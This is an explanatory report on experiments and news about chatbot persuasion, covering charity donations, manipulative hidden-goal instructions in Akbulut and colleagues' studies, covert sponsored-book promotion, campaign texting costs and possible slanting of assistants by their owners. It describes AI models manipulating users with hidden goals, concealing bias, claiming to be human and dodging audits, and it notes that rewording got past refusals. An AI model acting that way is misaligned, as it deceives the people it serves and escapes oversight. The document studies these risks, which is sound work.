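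The most likely reason is that the messages changed some people's opinions and led others to sign. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures rose mainly among those who had. Someone who already supports a petition may never have bothered to sign it, so facts add little and a direct request may be enough. Political scientists call changing people's opinions "persuasion" and getting supporters to act "mobilization".

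Conversations can mobilize many people to act while barely changing their opinions, and an experiment that records only opinions would miss those actions. For a harmful cause, the people to worry about may be those who already sympathize with it but have not yet acted.

### Donations to charity

The table above includes donations that were a side effect of asking for a signature. In the last of the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues made a donation the goal. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the firm, while a control group discussed something unrelated. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Each of the 2,888 participants could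 then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Claude raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points (interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). Claude's effect was about three times as large, though this ratio is imprecise because the estimate of the canvassers' effect is imprecise.

Part of Claude's lead over the canvassers came from persuading more people to give. The share who donated anything was 6.0 percentage points higher. Those who donated also gave a larger share of their bonus, by an average of 12.9 percentage points. This second comparison is less reliable because Claude may have persuaded some people who would have refused a canvasser, which would make the two groups of donors different.

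About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate to the charity. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations, and the difference between their effects was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. Some people may have forgotten the original conversation, and others may have felt that they had already done their share.

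The charity still had the money from the first decision. If participants had signed up for a monthly payment, a change of mind lasting ten minutes could have produced income for years, because the payments would have continued until cancelled. With commitments like this, including subscriptions and loans, how hard the decision is to reverse matters more than how long the opinion lasts.

### Investments, supplements and books

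Petitions and charities mostly serve causes that people are glad to support. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined choices where a persuader might want to mislead someone. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the organizations that asked for support on policies, and they told participants this afterwards.

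In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false claims of urgency. In another, it had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. Participants in the control group turned over cards that also argued for one side. The results below therefore compare the model with one-sided text, which is harder to beat than no persuasion.

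| Subject | Beliefs | A commitment without payment | A commitment with real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More change | More people signed a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | More change | No clear difference in requests for a financial adviser | More people invested their bonus |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference in requests for a health adviser | No clear difference in bonuses spent on a supplement |

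In health, the model with manipulative instructions persuaded more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but it did not get more of them to spend their bonus on a supplement. The model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it more cautious.

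Comparisons between countries also showed a gap between belief and action. On health and public policy, participants in India moved toward a stronger version of their initial view less often than participants elsewhere, but they were more willing to make commitments, whether or not these involved money. Results from one country may therefore not predict those in another, even if opinions change by the same amount.

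The petition result partly reflects the result on beliefs. Participants always saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted a signature only if it supported the model's goal. A model that persuaded more people would therefore collect more signatures even if it made no one more willing to sign a petition.

Telling the model to manipulate people made it use manipulative methods more often, but its effects on what people believed and did were usually similar with and without those instructions. At least one of the eight methods the researchers looked for appeared in 30.3 percent of its replies on policy with the instructions and 8.8 percent without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but may not be the cause, since a model may appeal to guilt after its other arguments have failed.

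A model had its largest effect on people's choices in shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books pick one to keep from a real catalog. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". People who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The share was 26.8 percent with a chatbot that placed those books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2 percent when the chatbot actively promoted them.

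When people were warned and the books were labeled as sponsored, this fell to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its intentions was less effective, at 40.7 percent, but only 14.6 percent of participants reported noticing any bias.

An effect of almost 39 percentage points is far larger than any average effect on political opinions, but the decision was also much easier to influence, because most readers have no settled view on which of several unfamiliar novels to pick. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in exchange for the book, roughly two thirds of participants took the money, so most valued their choice at less than a dollar. This share did not differ reliably between conditions, so the chatbot changed which book people picked without detectably changing how attached they were to it.

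After learning about the sponsorship, some people who had been keeping their book asked for the dollar instead. The share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the conditions where the chatbot had promoted books, and by 1.2 points with the search page. About a third had initially kept their book, so a 5-point drop is about one in seven of them. Most stood by their choice, perhaps because they liked the book or because a dollar was too little to make them reconsider.

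### Why small acts say little about costly ones

All these acts were easy. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their effects may not carry over to decisions with higher stakes, such as whether to get vaccinated. A simple model shows how far wrong it could go to apply the petition figure to a dangerous act. Suppose people differ in how inclined they are to do something, and each person does it if that inclination $a$ exceeds a threshold $c$, which is higher for costlier acts. If a conversation adds $\delta$ to everyone's inclination, the share of people who act rises by

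$$\Pr(a > c-\delta)-\Pr(a > c)$$

This is the share of people who were less than $\delta$ below the threshold. For an easy act, many people may be that close. If inclinations follow a bell curve, the threshold is at the average, and the conversation adds half a standard deviation, the share who act rises from 50 to 69 percent, about the same increase as in the second petition experiment. If the threshold is instead four standard deviations above the average, the same conversation raises the number who act from about 3 in 100,000 to 23 in 100,000. That increase is only 0.02 percentage points, about a thousandth of the increase for the easy act, but seven times as many people act as before.

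The petition experiments can't show which part of this calculation would hold for a dangerous act. People may resist being pushed toward such an act much more than they resist a request to sign something, in which case $\delta$ would be close to zero. But $\delta$ could also be larger than in a seven-minute chat if someone had talked to the same chatbot every night for months. The number of people far out on the curve also depends on its exact shape, and an experiment reveals little about that shape when half the participants are willing to perform the act.

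The setting of the experiments also makes acting easier. Participants gave away money the researchers had given them minutes before, which is probably easier than giving away wages. They had good reason to trust a university study not to ask them to do anything harmful. The petitions were for established organizations, and signing one exposed people to little more than unwanted email. Research ethics rules out most tests without these protections. Akbulut and colleagues had to design their experiments so that even a participant fully deceived by the model could not come to real harm.

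Many acts with serious consequences take time, which gives a persuaded person a chance to reconsider. Someone who decides during a chat to stop taking a medicine has to stick to that decision every day, and a doctor or relative may notice. If the change of mind fades as quickly as changes in policy opinions do, many such decisions will not last. But sending one's savings to a fraudster takes a few minutes and is hard to undo, so a change of mind that lasts only as long as the conversation can be enough.

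## What it costs to reach and persuade people

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. A campaign, charity or fraudster has to find its own listeners, which costs money even when the model is almost free. The cost of persuading someone therefore depends on the cost of getting people into a conversation as well as on how persuasive the conversation is.

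### A price for each persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate what it costs to reach and persuade people with a chatbot. They ran two experiments to measure the effect of a conversation, then bought ads to find out what it costs to get someone to start one.

The first experiment asked 5,198 people on Prolific whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Others had a short conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, typically typing about 100 words. A control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.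 In half of the chatbot conditions, the model claimed to be human, which made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered tuition, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage, where the model argued the conservative side. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the ads, and on the five-point scale the ads did better by 0.06 points. Newer models may do better than the ads, since the later benchmarking study by three of the same researchers found chatbots much more persuasive than a video about tuition.

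To estimate the cost of a conversation, Chen and colleagues tried two ads on Meta's platforms, one of which offered people a dollar to chat. They also calculated what a campaign would pay on Prolific.

| Way of finding people | Spending on recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation, including the model | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad without payment | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
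| Meta ad offering $1 | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that conversations have the same lasting effect as in the first experiment. If a net 5 in 100 people still hold the new opinion after five weeks, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations, which cost about $53 at $2.64 each. A "persuaded voter" here means one more supporter of a tuition policy, who may not vote differently.

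Nearly all of the $2.64 spent per conversation went toward getting people to take part, with 94 cents for the ad and $1.65 for gift cards. The gift cards cost more than the promised dollar per conversation, perhaps because some people collected one without saying anything. The model cost about 5 cents, so a free one would reduce the cost per conversation by 2 percent and the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $52.

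These figures rest on very few conversations. Only 55 people responded to the unpaid ad, so chance alone gives a range of about $57 to $97 per persuaded voter. The count also includes people who sent only one message, while the typical participant in the experiments took four turns. Of the 102 people who answered the paid ad, 73 wrote at least twice, and counting only them raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

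### The comparison with advertising

Chen and colleagues estimate that conventional campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, so the chatbot looks cheap by comparison. They base this figure on YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip, which political practitioners priced at about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. Ads have smaller effects outside surveys, so the researchers had to estimate how much of the effect would remain when viewers are waiting for another video to start.

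They asked 12 experts on campaigns and survey experiments. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Chen and colleagues used the 1 percent, on the grounds that effects in real campaigns are often minimal and that experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. One percent of a 5-point effect is 0.05 points, so a campaign needs 2,000 views for each persuaded voter, at a cost of $100. Other answers from the same experts, or Google's own prices, give very different results:

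| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost at $50 per thousand views | Cost at $8.10 per thousand views (the top of Google's range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 | $16 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 | $1.16 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.67 | $0.27 |

At $50 per thousand views, ads become cheaper than the chatbot once a little over 2 percent of their effect survives. The median expert expected seven times that share to survive.

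Chen and colleagues made no such deduction for the chatbot. They assumed that people who clicked on an ad would respond as strongly as the paid participants from Prolific, although the transcripts showed that the paid participants were more willing to engage. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its effect, it would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. It probably keeps more than an ad does, since typing a reply takes some attention, while a viewer can look away from an ad. Still, the comparison of $48 to $74 for the chatbot with $100 for ads combines the most pessimistic assumption about ads with the most optimistic one about chatbots, so it is closer to the chatbot's best case than to a forecast. The researchers describe the calculation as a bounding exercise and list both assumptions among its limitations.

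Another mismatch is that the lasting 5-point effect comes from the three-minute video, while the price is for ordinary ads. The second experiment tested short ads but had no follow-up.

The comparison changes if chatbots are more persuasive than ads. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that in one published experiment a conversation was about four times as persuasive as television ads from recent presidential elections. That ratio compares chatbots in one study with ads in others, whereas Chen and colleagues tested both within the same experiments. If an ad does have only a quarter of the chatbot's effect, the break-even point rises from 2 percent to about 8 percent, which is still below the median expert's estimate.

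### Which input matters most

The whole calculation fits in one formula. Let $c$ be the cost of putting an invitation in front of one person, $q$ the share of those people who have a conversation, and $m$ the cost of holding it, including any payment to the listener. Let $E$ be the immediate effect, as the net share of listeners who change their answer, and $r$ the share of that effect that remains. One lasting change costs

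$$\frac{c/q+m}{E\,r}$$

The Meta ad that offered a dollar reached 8,253 people at 1.2 cents each, and 1.24 percent of them replied. Dividing the cost per person by the reply rate gives an ad cost of 94 cents per conversation. With $m$ at $1.70, $E$ at 13 percent and $r$ at 38 percent, the formula gives the $53 in the table.

The next table changes one input at a time. Its low and high values come from studies in earlier sections or from figures in this section, except for the invented 0.1 percent engagement rate, the halved contact cost and the two prices for the model.

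| Input | Value in the study | Favorable value | Cost | Unfavorable value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, per conversation | 5 cents | Free | $52 | 50 cents | $62 |
| Contact, per person | 1.2 cents | Half as much | $43 | 5 cents | $115 |
| Engagement rate | 1.24% | 10% | $36 | 0.1% | $267 |
| Immediate effect | 13 points | 20 points | $34 | 4 points | $172 |
| Retention | 38% | 100% | $20 | 14% | $145 |

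The immediate effect of 4 points is close to what Myers and Rosenbluth report for the American presidential race, where about 1 in 25 voters moved to the candidate the chatbot favored. In Canada and Poland, about 1 in 10 did. Changing someone's vote for president is therefore likely to cost several times as much as changing their opinion on tuition.

Halving the effect or the retention always doubles the cost, because the rest of the calculation is divided by both. Halving engagement adds only $19 when most of the budget goes on gift cards, but nearly doubles the cost when the campaign relies on ads alone, as in the unpaid version. The model's price hardly matters in either case.

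A campaign can improve several inputs at once. Choosing the most responsive people might raise the effect by half, which would lower the $53 to about $35. Talking to people the day before the vote avoids almost all the fading, but Chen and colleagues note that ads tend to cost more as an election approaches. If contact costs 5 cents instead of 1.2 cents, the election-eve price rises from $20 to $44. Cheap persuasion training improves only the effect and doesn't help bring people into the conversation.

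The 2 percent saving comes from comparing cheap models with slightly cheaper ones. The saving is much larger when a model replaces a person, the older alternative to a chatbot. If a canvasser earns $30 an hour and spends 14 minutes on a conversation, wages add $7, so a conversation that starts with the unpaid ad costs $10.63 instead of $3.68. Using a model instead of a person therefore cuts the cost of one short chat by about two thirds.

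The saving grows with the length of the relationship, since a persuader has to attract someone's attention only once. At the same rate, a hundred hours of conversation over several months would cost $3,000 in wages, or $100 if a model costs a dollar an hour. Few campaigns would spend $3,000 on one voter, but a fraudster might spend it on one victim, and could now pursue 30 victims for the same money. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that the number of people available to run scams and coercive personalized campaigns has long limited them.

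### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns tried such conversations with real voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026, mostly by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Vector Political, a Democratic firm that had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 percent. The Meta ad that offered a dollar had almost the same response rate. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, texted 23,000 people, and about 400 of them, or 1.7 percent, had a conversation with its chatbot.

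Vector's rate may not be per person, because a campaign can text the same voter several times. What counts as a conversation is also unclear. In July, Vector's Marty Santalucia said in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that 5 to 10 percent of people reply to a text, and 10 to 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more messages. Multiplied together, these ranges give 0.5 to 2 percent of the people texted, so the 35,000 could be roughly the people who had a long exchange. But he told CBS News that the same 10 to 20 percent stay for at least an hour, which is a different measure, especially by text, where an hour can include long pauses.

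If a text costs 4 cents to send, each conversation would cost about $3.50 at Vector's engagement rate. If the effect were as large as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, each lasting change of opinion would cost about $70, and the firm's 35,000 conversations would have produced 1,750 such changes, spread over every race in which it worked.

These are a vendor's own counts, and neither Vector nor Parsi's campaign gave a comparison with similar voters who received no text, so the true number could be anything from zero upwards. Vector also says it trained its model in deep canvassing, which in the *Science* study worked less well than a plain instruction to persuade.

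Campaigns may use these systems more to learn where voters stand than to persuade them. Convos, another company, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again. Parsi's campaign also got every transcript, and he personally phoned people the chatbot had rated as strongly opposed to him. A chatbot that changed no minds could still be worth its cost if it found supporters who needed only a reminder to vote.

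A few people do become deeply involved. Santalucia described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. This is one story chosen by the person selling the product, and it doesn't show whether her vote changed. But a campaign that sends millions of texts will reach some people like her and will have a record of what they said.

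A randomized trial could replace the guesswork. Researchers could wait until someone replies to a text, then randomly assign that person to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation. Since everyone in the comparison would be willing to chat, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a 5-point effect, provided they also answered a survey later. Vector's 35,000 conversations could have supported many such trials. Randomly choosing which voters to text would require far more people, because about 99 in 100 never have a conversation. A 5-point effect on the 1.2 percent who do is 0.06 points overall, and detecting it would take about 11 million people in each group. Other forms of texting have received this kind of scrutiny, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that two-way texting by human volunteers measurably affects what voters do.

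After the election, Jefferson Public Radio's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) cited an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that campaigns spent at least $187 million on ads made with AI. More than 90 percent of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The headline overstates the evidence, which consists of strategists' and voters' opinions. A losing candidate's ads may have persuaded some voters, but too few to win. The ads were also videos for a mass audience, so their success or failure would be weak evidence about how well conversations with AI persuade people.

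### Voters who start the conversation themselves

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT in September 2026. He outlined his political beliefs and asked how the candidates for each office compared. A campaign would have had to pay several dollars for a few minutes of his attention, but he started the conversation with ChatGPT himself.

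Surveys give different estimates of how many people use chatbots for election information. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, in which 8 percent said they were using chatbots for this purpose. Of those, 76 percent wanted to know where candidates stood and 40 percent wanted suggestions for how to vote. NPR cites a September survey by a foundation linked to political consultants, in which about one in five voters consulted chatbots for election news and voting. The two surveys asked about different things, and voters follow politics more closely than adults in general, but this may not explain the whole gap.

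Even Pew's lower figure is far larger than the campaigns' efforts. The United States has about 260 million adults, so 8 percent is about 21 million people, or about 600 times the number of conversations that Vector reported. The 3.2 percent of adults who wanted suggestions for how to vote number about 8 million.

Yale researchers had about 2,500 people who use chatbots every week ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok about the elections in October, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Thirty-six percent asked for help choosing a candidate. When people gave no information about their own views, only Grok recommended a candidate at all regularly, in 14 percent of conversations. Once people had explained their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations and Claude in 40 percent, with Gemini and Grok in between. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations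 were accurate or changed anyone's vote.

Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September, 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting and only 0.01 percent, or about 25 conversations, asked for a recommendation. These figures are lower than Pew's, but Anthropic counted conversations and Pew counted people. Someone who talks to Claude 300 times in a year and asks about the election once belongs in Pew's 8 percent, though the question makes up only a third of one percent of that person's conversations. Yale's 36 percent is higher than either because participants had joined a study in which they were supposed to ask about the elections.

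How often ChatGPT recommended candidates also varied with how people asked. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you*, a 2026 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit that sent the same questions through real users' accounts in five states with close Senate races. Before the election, ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers to people who stated one priority, such as the cost of childcare. About a week afterwards, when the question was whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616. Both rates are far below the 79 percent in the Yale study, where people could explain their views over several turns. An audit that sends single questions can therefore miss how ChatGPT responds in longer conversations.

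### Reach against persuasiveness

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it was so hard to reach people with them. If all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States took part, 5,500 voters would be persuaded. The researchers estimate that showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. They call this a possible upper bound because the ads came from a university, which people tend to trust more than other sponsors.

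The case for treating reach as decisive is that it varies far more than persuasiveness. The best combination of model, instruction and training in the *Science* study had less than twice the average effect. The number of people reached can differ by a factor of hundreds, as it did between Vector's conversations and the voters who consulted a chatbot on their own. Audience size is therefore a better guide than persuasiveness to which persuader will change the most minds.

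This argument is reassuring about a campaign that starts with no audience, but much less so about a company that already has one. When people open the conversation themselves, the contact cost $c$ is zero, and nobody needs a gift card. The only remaining cost is the 5 cents for the model, which works out to $1 for each lasting change of opinion. David Rand, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, warns in Wilkins' *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds* that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they put "a thumb on the scale".

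The same cost difference applies to rare effects. If one conversation in a thousand had a very large effect on the listener, a persuader who had to recruit people with the paid ad would spend $2,640 on average to produce one such case, while the owner of an assistant would spend $50. The one-in-a-thousand rate is hypothetical, but the ratio between the two costs would be the same at any rate.

An owner would still need a substantial effect to decide an election. In the earlier example of a close race with 10 million voters, just over 25,000 people have to switch. If 8 percent of voters consult a chatbot, about 3 percent of those 800,000 people would have to change sides. This is not far below the 1 in 25 who did so in the American experiment, where the chatbot openly argued for a candidate and researchers measured the change immediately. An assistant with half of the market would have to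 switch about 6 percent of its users. If one voter in five consults a chatbot, as in the consultants' survey, all assistants together would have to switch only a little over 1 percent of their users. An owner could therefore plausibly change a very close result, but probably not with a slant that moved hardly anyone.

A larger slant would be easier to notice. The Princeton team compared ChatGPT's answers with its memory of the user switched on and off, and had two AI models from different companies rate the partisan slant of each answer. With memory on, answers leaned toward the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. An audit this sensitive would probably detect an assistant that favored one party in all its answers, but would be less likely to detect one that did so only for a small group of undecided voters, or only late in a long conversation.

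Auditors also can't rely on persuasive language as a warning sign. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) sent simulated everyday requests for information and advice to five models that had not been instructed to persuade. They then used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all the answers, including its own, for 40 persuasive techniques. It detected at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 answers. The definition of persuasion was broad and included encouragement and appeals to logic, but only 63 percent of popular human replies on Reddit met it. The study did not measure any effect on people, but it suggests that a slanted assistant could sound exactly like an ordinary one and differ only in which facts it chose.

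Operators of covert accounts can also avoid paying for ads by joining discussions that people are already having, though they have to pay for the accounts and lose them when a platform finds out. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that influence operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. Hiding that an account is run by AI may have little effect on how persuasive it is, since it made no difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment whether Claude claimed to be human. The unauthorized experiment on Reddit showed that such accounts can go unnoticed on a busy forum for a time, but it did not reliably measure their effect.

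### When both sides persuade

All these costs are for a campaign with no opponent. Suppose one campaign holds 35,000 conversations and its opponent holds 30,000, and that the conversations are equally persuasive and cost $2.64 each. The first campaign gains 1,750 people and loses 1,500, for a net gain of 250. It spends $92,400, or about $370 for each person in that net gain, which is seven times what it would have paid without an opponent. Yet if it stopped to save the money, it would be 1,500 people behind.

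Competition also makes voters harder and more expensive to reach. Campaigns that bid for the same ads drive up the price, and a voter who already gets six texts a day is less likely to answer another. Some people in the texting industry told KERA News that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve. An engagement rate of 1 or 2 percent while the practice is new may therefore fall once every campaign does it.

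The effects cancel only if the two sides have similar models and similar audiences. AI had an advantage of 5 or 6 points over debaters and canvassers, so a campaign with a chatbot would gain roughly that much per conversation over a rival that relied on people. If both campaigns had the same model, the one that reached more voters would have the advantage. Myers and Rosenbluth quote the *Science* study's warning of a "substantial persuasive advantage to powerful actors". Control of a popular assistant would be such an advantage, and rivals could not easily match it by spending money.

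The large assistants may not all lean the same way. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which the research studio Convovo required models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 percent. Convovo ran the test through the developer interface. The consumer versions of both models declined to answer the same question, as OpenAI pointed out, but Tapan Parikh, who led the research, said that simple rewording got around the refusals and produced mostly the same choices.

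The effects of assistants with opposite leanings would cancel out if each had an equal share of undecided voters. But if people choose the assistant that matches their politics, each one will mostly reach people who already lean the same way. It would then convert few of its users, but it might make them more certain or more likely to vote. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behavior, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that pushes people further in the direction they were leaning, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

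Both sides may also reach the same person. The closest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments, where a second, corrective conversation more than undid the average effect of the first. But a rival campaign, unlike the correcting model, would not have the transcript of the first conversation and might not know that the conversation had taken place.

Competition protects people least where nobody is paying to argue the other side. Both parties have money to spend on a swing voter, but no opposing campaign exists for the target of a scam, or for someone whom a chatbot is persuading to give up a medicine. These effects also don't cancel out across people, as votes for opposing candidates do. A person who stops a necessary treatment is harmed no matter how many others a different chatbot has persuaded to continue theirs.
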